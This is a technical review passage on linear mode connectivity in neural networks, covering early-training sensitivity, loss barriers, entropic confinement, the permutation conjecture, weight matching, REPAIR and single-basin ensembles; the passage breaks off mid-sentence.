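For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a gradient disturbance of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large loss barrier. Kwok and colleagues then applied disturbances of this scale to fewer and fewer weights, and disturbing a single weight still produced a large barrier. This change is smaller than the rounding differences between two runs on the same graphics processor.

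The sensitivity fades quickly. The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through training, only a 10% disturbance produced any barrier.

Jordan found that multiplying one weight by 1.001 led to almost as much disagreement as using new random seeds, which fits this result. Kwok and colleagues add that the two runs also end in different basins. To check whether the runs had found the same function with its neurons in a different order, they lined up the neurons with a matching algorithm, but this didn't lower the barriers at all. A better algorithm might, but the same one does lower barriers between networks with different initial weights, so the runs more likely learned different functions.

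The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where small differences grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between the two copies and in the barrier, but didn't find it in either. Their experiments show that training is extremely sensitive at the start, but not that it is chaotic in the technical sense.

A longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate climbs from near zero) and a shallower, wider network each reduced the sensitivity. With both, a disturbance at the start still produced a barrier. The evidence on batch size is unclear. According to the main text, larger batches made training more stable, but according to the appendix, they raised the barriers.

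Networks that start from pretrained weights are much harder to separate. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then trained it further on CIFAR-10. Disturbances of up to 1% left no measurable barrier between the final networks, even though they were about 40 apart in weight space. But more pretraining doesn't always lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues also compared versions of the language model BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers on two of five language tasks.

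### Ridges on the way down

A barrier between two trained networks doesn't show when it formed. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, propose picturing the loss surface as a mountainside with ridges at many heights. Two training runs that separate near the top may come down on opposite sides of the mountain, while runs that separate lower down end up in the same valley, with at most a low ridge between them.

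They tested the picture by measuring training error on the line between two copies throughout training, again for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The copies behaved differently depending on the split point:

- **At initialisation.** A wide ridge of high error separated the copies during the whole of training.
- **After one or two epochs.** The copies went down together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a lower ridge rose between them and stayed until the end.
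- **After 15 epochs.** Only a small bump appeared.

This agrees with the split-point test, in which ResNet-20 became stable at step 2,000, or about epoch 5. Singh and colleagues also found that copies split earlier ended up at a wider angle to each other, and that the direction in which they differed was fixed sooner.

The height of the barrier depends on more than the distance between the copies. Let $d$ be the difference between the two final weight vectors and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the Hessians at the two ends. A Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it measures how steeply the loss curves upwards in each direction. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line has a loss of about

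$$L_1 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,d^\top H_1 d \quad\text{or}\quad L_2 + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}\,d^\top H_2 d,$$

depending on which end the estimate starts from. Weighting the first estimate by $1-\alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$, then subtracting the straight-line average of $L_1$ and $L_2$, gives

$$B(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\; d^\top\big(\alpha H_1 + (1-\alpha)H_2\big)\,d.$$

Two copies can therefore be far apart without a barrier if they differ only in directions where the loss hardly curves.

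The formula estimates the barrier only roughly. Singh and colleagues illustrate how a barrier arises with the one-weight loss $(\theta+1)^2(\theta-1)^2$, which has minima at $-1$ and $1$. The barrier is 1, but the formula gives 4 because it assumes the loss keeps curving upwards all the way from each minimum. For ResNet-20, the formula's estimates were about the right size.

### What linearly connected copies have in common

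Yunis looked for what copies with a shared early history have in common inside their weight matrices. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_j \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top.$$

Each piece maps one pattern in the layer's input, the vector $v_j$, to one pattern in the output, $u_j$. The singular value $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the piece, and the top singular vectors belong to the strongest pieces.

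Yunis trained networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Removing the weaker half of the singular components from every weight matrix except the last left the loss close to that of the full network. The top singular vectors also settled into their final directions earlier than the others.

He then ran split-point experiments on all four and compared the pieces of the two final copies. The copies shared a small number of top singular vectors when there was no barrier between them, but not otherwise. As a control, he trained networks with different early histories, using the same split time and the same data order after the split. These had a barrier and no shared top vectors, so the shared vectors come from the common history, not the architecture or the data.

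Yunis also added random noise to the weights early in training, before the top vectors had settled. As he increased the noise, the barrier appeared and the top vectors stopped agreeing at the same time. He suggests that averaging two copies keeps the strong pieces they share and shrinks only the weak ones that differ, so the loss rises little. The experiment doesn't prove this, because noise strong enough to disturb the top vectors disturbs everything else too.

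Networks that start out as one training run can still end up different. When Yunis split off several copies from one point in training, random weighted averages of their final weights had a lower training loss than the copies themselves, so the copies all lay in one basin. But when the networks didn't fit the training data perfectly, each copy correctly classified some examples that at least one other copy got wrong.

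He could not detect the start of linear connectivity from the local shape of the surface. The Hessian had slightly negative curvature in some directions throughout training, and the loss between two possible next steps looked convex nearly all the time. Neither measure changed noticeably at the split point from which copies stay connected.

### Different data, batch size and learning rate

Copies can also diverge because they train on different data. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights on separate halves of a dataset, with all other randomness fixed. With batches of 32 images, only networks with a single hidden layer stayed linearly connected. Deeper networks had a barrier between the copies or lost a lot of accuracy midway along the straight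 line between their weights.

Hepburn and colleagues treat the difference between the two halves as an extra source of noise in the gradient. They use an existing formula for the scale of the noise in stochastic gradient descent,

$$g = \varepsilon\left(\frac{N}{B} - 1\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $B$ the batch size. With 25,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.001, the noise scale is 0.78 for batches of 32 and 0.05 for batches of 512. If noise is what separates the copies, larger batches or a lower learning rate should keep them together. ResNets trained on halves of the handwritten digits behaved this way. The barrier shrank with each change until the copies were linearly connected, though deeper ResNets needed larger changes.

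These settings don't compensate for every difference in the data. Hepburn and colleagues trained one copy on 20% of the examples from half of the classes and 80% from the other half, and trained the other copy on the remaining examples. ResNet copies ended up in different basins under settings that had kept them together on balanced halves, while VGG-11 copies stayed in the same basin.

Their experiments also show that networks on the line between two trained networks can perform worse even when the loss has no barrier. For networks with three hidden layers trained on halves of CIFAR-10, the test loss had no barrier along the line, but accuracy in the middle was about 16% lower. These networks had overfitted, so their test loss was already high at both ends. In similar networks that Hepburn and colleagues trained from different initial weights, the training loss had a clear barrier where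 the test loss was flat. In another experiment, there was almost no loss barrier between two copies of a network trained on satellite images taken at different wavelengths, but average precision was up to 15% lower between them.

Hepburn and colleagues then compared the mistakes of ensemble members from one basin with those of members from different initial weights. The table shows how often two members were both wrong, and the test accuracy of the ensemble's averaged predictions on CIFAR-10.

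| Network | Members from | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | one basin | 19.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-22 | different initial weights | 10.5% | 8.1% | 78.2% |
| VGG-11 | one basin | 19.6% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
| VGG-11 | different initial weights | 11.2% | 7.6% | 78.0% |
| One hidden layer | one basin | 24.5% | 16.5% | 52.4% |
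| One hidden layer | different initial weights | 18.5% | 20.6% | 53.8% |

For ResNet-22 and VGG-11, ensemble members from the same basin repeated each other's mistakes almost twice as often as members from different basins. The gap was smaller for the network with one hidden layer, whose copies had weight vectors almost at right angles even when they were linearly connected.

The comparison probably overstates the disadvantage of staying in one basin. Hepburn and colleagues built the one-basin ensembles from points on the line between two trained networks, which lie closer together than separately trained copies would. Their figures for different initial weights also come from only two ensembles. The one-basin method does need far less training, since two runs can supply any number of members.

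### How noise can push a network along a flat valley

Noise early in training explains why runs diverge, but not why they stay apart. Once training has reached low loss, the slope along a path connecting two solutions is close to zero, so random steps should be able to move the weights along it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, argue that the noise in these steps pushes the weights back toward the ends of the path, because the low-loss valley gets narrower away from them.

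Their example has two variables. A particle moves in a valley with the loss

$$V(x,y) = \tfrac12\, g(y)\, x^2, \qquad g(y) > 0.$$

The floor of the valley is the line $x = 0$, where the loss is zero for every $y$. The function $g(y)$ is the curvature across the valley, so the valley is narrow where $g$ is large. The particle moves downhill and receives random kicks of strength $T$, which plays the role of temperature:

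$$\dot x = -g(y)\,x + \xi_x, \qquad \dot y = -\tfrac12\, g'(y)\,x^2 + \xi_y.$$

Suppose that $x$ settles much faster than $y$ moves. At a given $y$, the kicks spread the particle out across the valley while the walls push it back. The average of $x^2$ changes at the rate $-2g\langle x^2\rangle + 2T$, which is zero when

$$\langle x^2\rangle = \frac{T}{g(y)}.$$

Putting this average into the equation for $y$ gives

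$$\dot y = -\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)} + \xi_y = -\frac{d}{dy}\left[\frac{T}{2}\ln g(y)\right] + \xi_y.$$

The particle therefore moves along the floor as if the floor sloped, with an effective potential of $\tfrac{1}{2}T\ln g(y)$. Di Carlo and colleagues give $T\ln g(y)$ because their derivation drops the factor of ½ that comes from differentiating $V$. This changes the strength of the force but not its direction. Their formula would be exact if the valley had two equally steep directions across it instead of one.

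The force exists because the particle is rarely exactly on the valley floor. Where the valley narrows ahead, the steepest way down from its side points partly backwards, towards the wider part. Physicists call this force entropic because it comes from the larger number of low-loss positions in the wide part, not from a difference in height. The force disappears when $T = 0$. In neural network training, $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

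In the long run, the time the particle spends at each $y$ is proportional to $e^{-V_{\text{eff}}/T}$, which here is $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. It therefore spends half as much time where the valley is four times as steep. That is a weak barrier, but each further steep direction multiplies the effect. If 100 directions all became four times as steep, the factor would be $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. The noise in real training is less regular and depends more on direction than in this example, so such figures don't carry over directly.

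The force can also bring solutions together. In Goodfellow and colleagues' two-layer model, the solutions $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ lie on a curve of zero loss that passes through $(1,1)$. The curvature across this curve is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which is 8.5 at the two solutions and 4 at $(1,1)$. Noise would therefore push both solutions towards $(1,1)$, where they would meet. Whether noise keeps runs apart depends on where the curvature is highest along the paths between real networks.

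### Curvature along real paths

Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and connected them with AutoNEB, the path-finding method of Draxler and colleagues. They estimated the curvature at each point along the paths from the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and from its trace, which sums the curvature in all directions.

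The loss was often lower along the path than at its ends. It fell between the first and second points and then stayed about constant. The curvature rose sharply away from both ends and kept rising after the loss levelled off, so the drop in loss doesn't explain the increase.

Rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron can change the curvature without changing the function, which makes curvature a questionable guide to how well a network will perform on new data. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that this is not a problem here, because the steps of gradient descent respond to the actual curvature at the current weights.

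To observe the force directly, they placed a network at a point on one of these paths and trained it while holding it close to the path:

1. Take 15 ordinary steps of stochastic gradient descent.
2. Move the weights to the nearest point on the path.
3. Repeat.

Returning the network to the path after every step would remove the effect, because the force builds up over several steps away from the valley floor. With batches of 16 images and a learning rate of 0.02, the network moved back to the nearer end. Networks that started deeper inside the path took longer. The last part of the move was uphill, because the loss was higher at the end of the path than at the next point along.

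The strength of the drift changed with the noise as the two-variable example predicts. The time networks took to return grew roughly exponentially with batch size. Networks returned faster with higher learning rates, even after Di Carlo and colleagues multiplied the number of updates by the learning rate to correct for the larger steps. Adam and gradient descent with momentum produced a stronger drift than plain gradient descent.

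Without step 2, the networks left the path in other directions, so ordinary training is unlikely to follow such a path from one solution to another. The experiment shows which way the noise pushes a network that stays near the path, and its main runs all used the same path between one pair of networks.

### Barriers that outlast the loss barrier

Curvature also matters for networks with a shared history. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the split-point test with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, measuring the loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue along the straight line between the final copies. For each quantity, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest.

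When the two copies split early in training, the loss varied more than the curvature along the line between them. As the split moved later, the loss barrier shrank quickly but a bump in curvature remained, and for late splits the curvature varied more. A ResNet-20 and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Two copies can therefore share a basin, with no loss barrier between them, and still be separated by a region of higher curvature that noisy training tends to avoid.

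Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that early in training the loss determines which region a network enters, and that curvature has more influence later. They stress that a curvature barrier makes a crossing very unlikely but not impossible.

The main weakness of the explanation is the choice of paths. Many low-loss paths join any two solutions, and AutoNEB and straight lines each give only a particular kind. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias their results, though they found a similar rise in curvature with both methods. If another path between the same solutions stayed wide all the way, noise would not push a network back along it, and there would have to be another reason why training doesn't take it.

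## Whether separate solutions differ only in the order of their neurons

Noise and barriers may keep separate runs in different regions of the loss surface, but because of permutation symmetry, networks in different regions can compute the same function. Some barriers between separately trained networks could therefore exist only because their neurons are in a different order.

### A barrier without any diversity

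Take a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The neurons' incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1, so the network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

Swapping the two neurons gives incoming weights of −1 and 1 and the same function. Halfway between the two weight vectors, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line between them, the output is $|1-2\alpha|\,|x|$. If the training examples are $x=-1$ and $x=1$, both with target 1, the squared error is 0 at the two ends and 1 in the middle, so the loss barrier is 1. The two networks still agree on every input, so an ensemble of them is no better than either one.

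The two-weight model is the opposite case, because its solutions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are different functions with no barrier between them.

Large networks have far more orderings than this one. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and $10^{55109}$ for a ResNet-50. Choosing the starting weights at random makes training equally likely to end in any of these orderings. Even if every run learned the same function, two runs would almost never have their neurons in the same order.

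### The permutation conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set whose members' neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. The formal version applies only to networks above some width. If it is true, most solutions that training reaches in wide networks lie in copies of a single basin, one for each ordering of the neurons.

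*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of this idea. In the weak form, every pair of networks has a reordering that connects them, and the reordering can depend on both networks. In the strong form, each network has a single reordering that works with all the others. The weak form is enough for two networks, but placing all the members of a five-network ensemble in one basin requires something closer to the strong form.

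The formula that Entezari and colleagues wrote down matches neither form. For any two solutions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in the set, it requires

$$B\big(P(\theta_1, Q(\theta_1)),\, \theta_2\big) \approx 0,$$

where $B$ is the barrier, $Q(\theta_1)$ is the order chosen for $\theta_1$, and $P$ applies it. The choice depends only on $\theta_1$, and $\theta_2$ can be any solution in the set, including $\theta_1$ itself. The reordered copy of $\theta_1$ must therefore connect linearly to the original $\theta_1$ and also to $\theta_2$. Those two straight segments join the original networks without any reordering of either end, which is much more than the informal statement asks for.

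Trying every ordering is impossible, so Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly by comparing networks trained from different seeds with random reorderings of a single trained network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks of different architectures, widths and depths, barriers were similar in the two groups. They also looked for orderings that lower the barriers using simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer and fewer bad moves. For wide fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, this search brought the barriers close to zero.

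The comparison of the two groups is weak evidence about the functions the networks compute. Reorderings of one network agree on every input, whereas the independently trained ResNet-164 networks of Garipov and colleagues disagreed on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 test images. Separate solutions therefore differ in more than the order of their neurons. The conjecture could still be true, because it concerns only the loss on the line between the networks.

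There is a proof for sufficiently wide networks with a single hidden layer, but it covers only their random weights before training.

Entezari and colleagues also measured how the barrier between ordinary, unaligned networks depends on depth and width. On handwritten digits, it was 0.02 for a network with one hidden layer and about 0.90 for VGG-16. The barrier rose quickly as layers were added. As width increased, it rose until the network was about just large enough to fit the training data, then fell. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, found a related pattern in theory for two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. As width grows, the barrier that remains after reordering the neurons falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

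### Weight matching

Using the conjecture requires finding a good ordering of the neurons. Weight matching, the fastest of three methods in *Git Re-Basin*, looks for the reordering of network B's neurons that brings its weights as close as possible to those of network A. Reordering doesn't change the length of B's weight vector, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product of the two weight vectors.

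With one hidden layer, the method scores each pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights. It then pairs the neurons one to one so that the total score is as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.

In the $|x|$ example, A's neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1, B's have −1 and 1, and all outgoing weights are 1. A's first neuron scores $1\cdot(-1) + 1\cdot 1 = 0$ with B's first neuron and $1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 = 2$ with B's second. A's second neuron scores 2 with B's first and 0 with B's second. The total is 0 if B's neurons keep their order and 4 if they are swapped, so weight matching swaps them. The two weight vectors are then identical, so there is no barrier between them.

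With several hidden layers, the problems depend on one another, since reordering one layer changes the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard, and that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best score. Their algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
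2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For layer $\ell$, hold the order of all other layers fixed and compute the table of scores
$$W_\ell^{A} P_{\ell-1} (W_\ell^{B})^\top + (W_{\ell+1}^{A})^\top P_{\ell+1} W_{\ell+1}^{B},$$
where $W_\ell$ holds the weights into layer $\ell$ and $P_\ell$ is the current reordering of that layer in B. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing ones.
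3. Solve the assignment problem for this table and update $P_\ell$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no layer changes.

No step can lower the total score, and the number of orderings is finite, so the algorithm always stops. It usually takes seconds to a few minutes, and it uses no training data.

The other two methods use data. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same training examples. The straight-through estimator learns the order of the neurons by minimising the loss halfway between the networks. It gave the lowest barriers, though by a fairly small margin, and took much more computation.

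### Where reordering works and where it fails

All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between two separately trained ResNet-20 networks, the first time anyone had done this for ResNets along a straight line. But the networks had to be very wide, and at the standard width a barrier remained. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2026) put the necessary width at 32 times the standard one for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier by 67%.

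If a barrier remains after reordering, either no ordering removes it or the algorithm missed one that does. There are so many orderings that Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for realistic networks. They constructed solutions that no reordering can connect linearly, but ordinary training doesn't find these. So even for the same network and data, linear connectivity after reordering depends on which solutions the training method finds.

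Matching also failed when Ainsworth and colleagues applied it early in training, and the barrier disappeared only gradually as training continued. However, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* reports that an ordering computed at the end of training works on earlier versions of the same networks. The early failure was therefore probably due to the matching algorithm. The random starting weights may already influence which neurons will match, but the match is hard to detect until training has strengthened it.

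### Collapsing activations

Deep networks pose a separate difficulty. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) examined the network halfway between two aligned networks and found that its neurons hardly responded to differences between inputs. In a 35-layer network, the activations in the last layers were nearly constant, so the network could no longer distinguish between inputs.

They explain this with a short calculation. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the inputs to a matched pair of neurons in the first layer, before the nonlinear function. In the averaged network, the corresponding neuron receives $(X_1+X_2)/2$. If the two have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, then

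$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\right) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1).$$

Identical neurons have $\rho = 1$ and lose no variance. In the $|x|$ example without reordering, the neurons receive $x$ and $-x$, so $\rho = -1$ and the variance falls to zero. Jordan and colleagues found that matched neurons in real networks typically have a correlation of about 0.4, which reduces the variance to 70% of the original. The calculation is exact only for the first layer. If every layer had the same effect, the variance would fall to about 8% of the original after seven layers.

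The REPAIR correction rescales and shifts the input to each neuron in the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those in the two original networks. This lowered the barrier by 90%, to 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 76 to 20 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

The correlation of 0.4 is also direct evidence that the two runs did not learn the same neurons in a different order. If they had, matched pairs would have a correlation close to 1. REPAIR makes the averaged network perform much better, but it doesn't make the two sets of features any more alike.

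### Very wide networks connect without reordering

The usual explanation for why width helps is that a wider layer gives each neuron more candidates for a close match. Ito and colleagues tested very wide networks without reordering their neurons. They averaged the weights of two separately trained networks, then rescaled the logits of the averaged network by one constant, fitted on a fifth of the test set.

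The accuracy of the averaged network rose steadily with width. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times the standard width on CIFAR-10, it was 2.7 percentage points below that of the original networks, compared with 5.1 points after weight matching. For a VGG-11 at 16 times the standard width, the gaps were 1.3 and 7.0 points. These results show that networks this wide can connect without reordering, but they are averages over three pairs and vary too much to show that reordering does harm. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging also left accuracy high.

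Ito and colleagues' explanation is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble. Let $z_a$ and $z_b$ be the outputs of a hidden layer in the two original networks, and let $W_a$ and $W_b$ be the weights into the next layer. Suppose that the averaged network's layer outputs $c\,(z_a+z_b)$ for some constant $c$. The next layer then receives

$$\tfrac12(W_a+W_b)\,c\,(z_a+z_b) = \tfrac{c}{2}\big(W_a z_a + W_b z_b + W_a z_b + W_b z_a\big).$$

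The last two terms vanish if each network's weights map the other network's activations to zero, which Ito and colleagues found to be approximately true in wide networks. If ReLU also acts separately on the two parts, the pattern continues, and each further layer adds another factor of ½. After $L$ layers, the logits are $(\tfrac12)^{L-1}$ times the mean of the two networks' logits. With four layers this factor is one eighth, so the averaged network predicts the same class as the ensemble but with much less confidence, which the rescaling corrects.

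The two networks share one set of weights and barely interfere with each other. This requires low-rank weight matrices, which respond to only a few directions in their input and leave room for a second network. Training with weaker weight decay (the penalty on large weights) raised the rank and restored the barrier.

The loss can stay flat along the line between two separately trained networks even if they learned quite different functions, because the network with their averaged weights can work as an ensemble of the two. Ito and colleagues ran these experiments only on small datasets, because larger problems would need enormous networks to reach the same regime.

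### Mixture-of-experts models and pretrained transformers

Newer architectures have other symmetries besides reordering single neurons. A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, the experts, and a gate that scores them for each input and combines their outputs according to the scores. Reordering the experts together with their gate weights doesn't change the function. Neither does adding the same amount to every expert's score, because the softmax function that turns scores into proportions depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same proportions as 5 and 4.

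Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that the gate has no other symmetries, under conditions that exclude special cases such as two identical experts. They also extended weight matching to experts and found that, in practice, reordering was enough to connect independently trained models linearly, both when the gate uses every expert and when it uses only the highest-scoring few.

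The question is harder for transformers because equivalent versions can differ by more than the order of their neurons. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, studied pairs of public models with up to about 7 billion weights. All layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared vector, the residual stream. Once the normalisation layers are in a suitable form, this vector can be rotated without changing the output, provided the weights that read and write it are rotated to match. Inside each attention head, one weight matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the output if another is multiplied by a matching inverse. These transformations are continuous, so the equivalent versions of a transformer form surfaces of infinitely many points.

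Li and Shen started from a version of weight matching that covers these symmetries. They then drew random points on the line between the two models, measured the loss there and adjusted the continuous transformations of both models to reduce it. This is much like how Garipov and colleagues trained a curve between fixed endpoints, except that the path stays straight and the endpoints move to equivalent positions. The table gives the loss barriers on ImageNet for the image model ViT-Large and on a collection of Wikipedia text for the language models.

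| Pair of models | No alignment | Weight matching | Trained alignment of both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone has almost no effect on the barrier, while trained alignment removes most of it. The two largest pairs are about the same size but have very different barriers, so size doesn't determine the barrier.

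Despite the low barrier on Wikipedia text, the aligned and averaged Pythia-1B model answered only 64.4% of SciQ science questions correctly, compared with 83.9% for the original model. Li and Shen attribute this partly to the small amount of text they used for alignment. They also used Wikipedia text both to train the alignment and to test the loss. On that text, the network one tenth of the way between the two Pythia-6.9B models had a perplexity of 9.7, compared with about 13 for the original models. Some of the low loss may therefore reflect adaptation to Wikipedia, as well as similarity between the models.

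Li and Shen suggest that independently trained networks converge to functionally similar solutions. The drop on SciQ is a reason to be cautious about this claim, as is Ito and colleagues' finding that dissimilar networks can be linearly connected.

### Reordering leaves diversity unchanged

Suppose A and B are separately trained networks with a barrier between them, and reordering B's neurons moves it into A's basin. B still gives the same prediction for every input, so the two networks disagree as much as before and their ensemble has the same error. A deep ensemble is as diverse after its members are aligned as it was when barriers separated them. Being in different basins therefore can't by itself cause an ensemble's diversity.

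In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the standard width on CIFAR-10 and aligned them in pairs by weight matching. The individual networks were about 94.96% accurate, and averaging the logits of a pair raised accuracy to 95.79%. Alignment doesn't change a network's predictions, so averaging the logits of the unaligned pairs would have given the same gain.

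Their main finding is that accuracy along the line between aligned networks A and B rises slightly near each end and falls towards the middle. At 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way from A towards B raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. At 4 times the standard width, moving a twentieth of the way raised it by 0.05 points. Moving the same distances in a random direction did not help, and neither did moving towards B without aligning it first.

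Kiss and colleagues found little sign that the gain came from knowledge transferred from B to A. The network near A correctly classified about 60 test images that A had misclassified. On average, B was also right on 40.7 of these, but an unrelated third network was right on 39.3. They suggest that moving towards an aligned network acts as regularisation (a constraint that helps a network do well on new data) and sharpens A's own decisions. A weight mixture with a small share of B therefore differs from an ensemble of the two. Its best accuracy was 95.16%, below the ensemble's 95.79%. Averaging the logits of the mixture with those of B gave 95.85%.

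If a network is wide enough for reordering its neurons to remove the barrier between solutions A and B, A's basin contains a reordered copy of B. The copy computes the same function as B, so the basin contains at least one function as different from A's as a separate run can supply. Methods that explore from A seldom find this copy because they stay close to where they started. The members of Hepburn and colleagues' one-basin ensembles, which repeated each other's mistakes, were also fairly close together on a line. Nearness in weight space or a shared training history can explain their lack of diversity without reference to barriers. Entezari and colleagues likewise list diversity and a common basin as separate requirements for an ensemble whose weights one wants to average.

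### When basins do track behaviour

Barriers that remain after neurons are reordered can still be informative. The clearest case is *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied copies of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned (trained further) for text classification. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of their final layer and the order of the training data.

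In one of the tasks, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Many models do well by checking whether the sentences share words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The diagnostic test HANS consists of such pairs. Copies that performed similarly on ordinary data varied widely in their performance on it.

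Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst models on the part of HANS that tests word overlap, and measured the loss on the lines between them using only ordinary test data. Models within each group were well connected, but barriers usually separated good models from bad ones. The models formed two basins. Those in the larger basin took account of sentence structure, though they sometimes relied on it too much and accepted any second sentence that was a grammatical part of the first. Those in the smaller basin treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

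The convexity gap, used to group the models, is the highest barrier on any section of the line between two models. An ordinary barrier can miss a bump in the middle of the line if the loss there stays below the loss at the ends. Grouping by convexity gap predicted performance on HANS far better than the sharpness of the loss surface around each model. Models trained to judge whether two questions have the same meaning split in a similar way, and the split predicted which models failed when the word order changed.

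As training continued, models well inside either basin moved further in, while some near the boundary drifted towards the larger basin.

Differences in neuron order probably do not explain these barriers, because the copies share their pretrained weights and their neurons should still match. Juneja and colleagues checked this by applying the matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head. The best order they found was the original one, though they note that a better order may exist. They did not test the continuous transformations that Li and Shen later used, but these matter less for models with a common starting point.

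Two of their other results weaken the link between basin and behaviour. The groups also differed somewhat on ordinary test data, so the basins may partly separate stronger models from weaker ones. In the basin whose models relied on shared words, the loss on HANS was much lower at points between two models than at the models themselves, so that basin contains models that generalise better than the ones training found there.

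In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) claim more generally that two image classifiers with no linear connection must use dissimilar mechanisms. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unaffected. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by their shape ignores a change of background, while one that relies on grass does not.

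This can be true only after allowing for reordering, because the two versions of the $|x|$ network have a barrier between them even though they respond identically to every change of input. The reverse doesn't follow either, since the two-weight model and Ito and colleagues' very wide networks both have linear connections between solutions that compute different functions. A barrier that remains after a thorough attempt at alignment is therefore evidence of a functional difference, but the absence of a barrier is little evidence that the functions are the same.

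Lubana and colleagues apply the claim to fine-tuning. If a classifier relies on a spurious attribute, such as a background that accompanies a class in the training data, fine-tuning it on new data can leave that reliance in place. Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, aims to change a chosen mechanism. They tested it on synthetic datasets, where they could control which attributes were spurious.

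## Ensembles whose members share one basin

In wide networks, where reordering neurons can bring separate solutions into one basin, that basin should be able to hold a diverse ensemble. But training may not find such an ensemble, and the ensemble may not be accurate. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tested this by building ensembles whose members all had to stay in one basin and comparing them with ordinary deep ensembles.

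The experiments used ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The networks were a ResNet-20 four times as wide as the standard version and a small vision transformer without pretraining.

### Joint connectivity

A basin requires every pair of modes to be linearly connected, but a mixture of all five weight vectors can still perform badly when every pair passes. Lion and colleagues therefore measured joint connectivity. For members with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, they drew random proportions $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M$ that add up to 1 and computed

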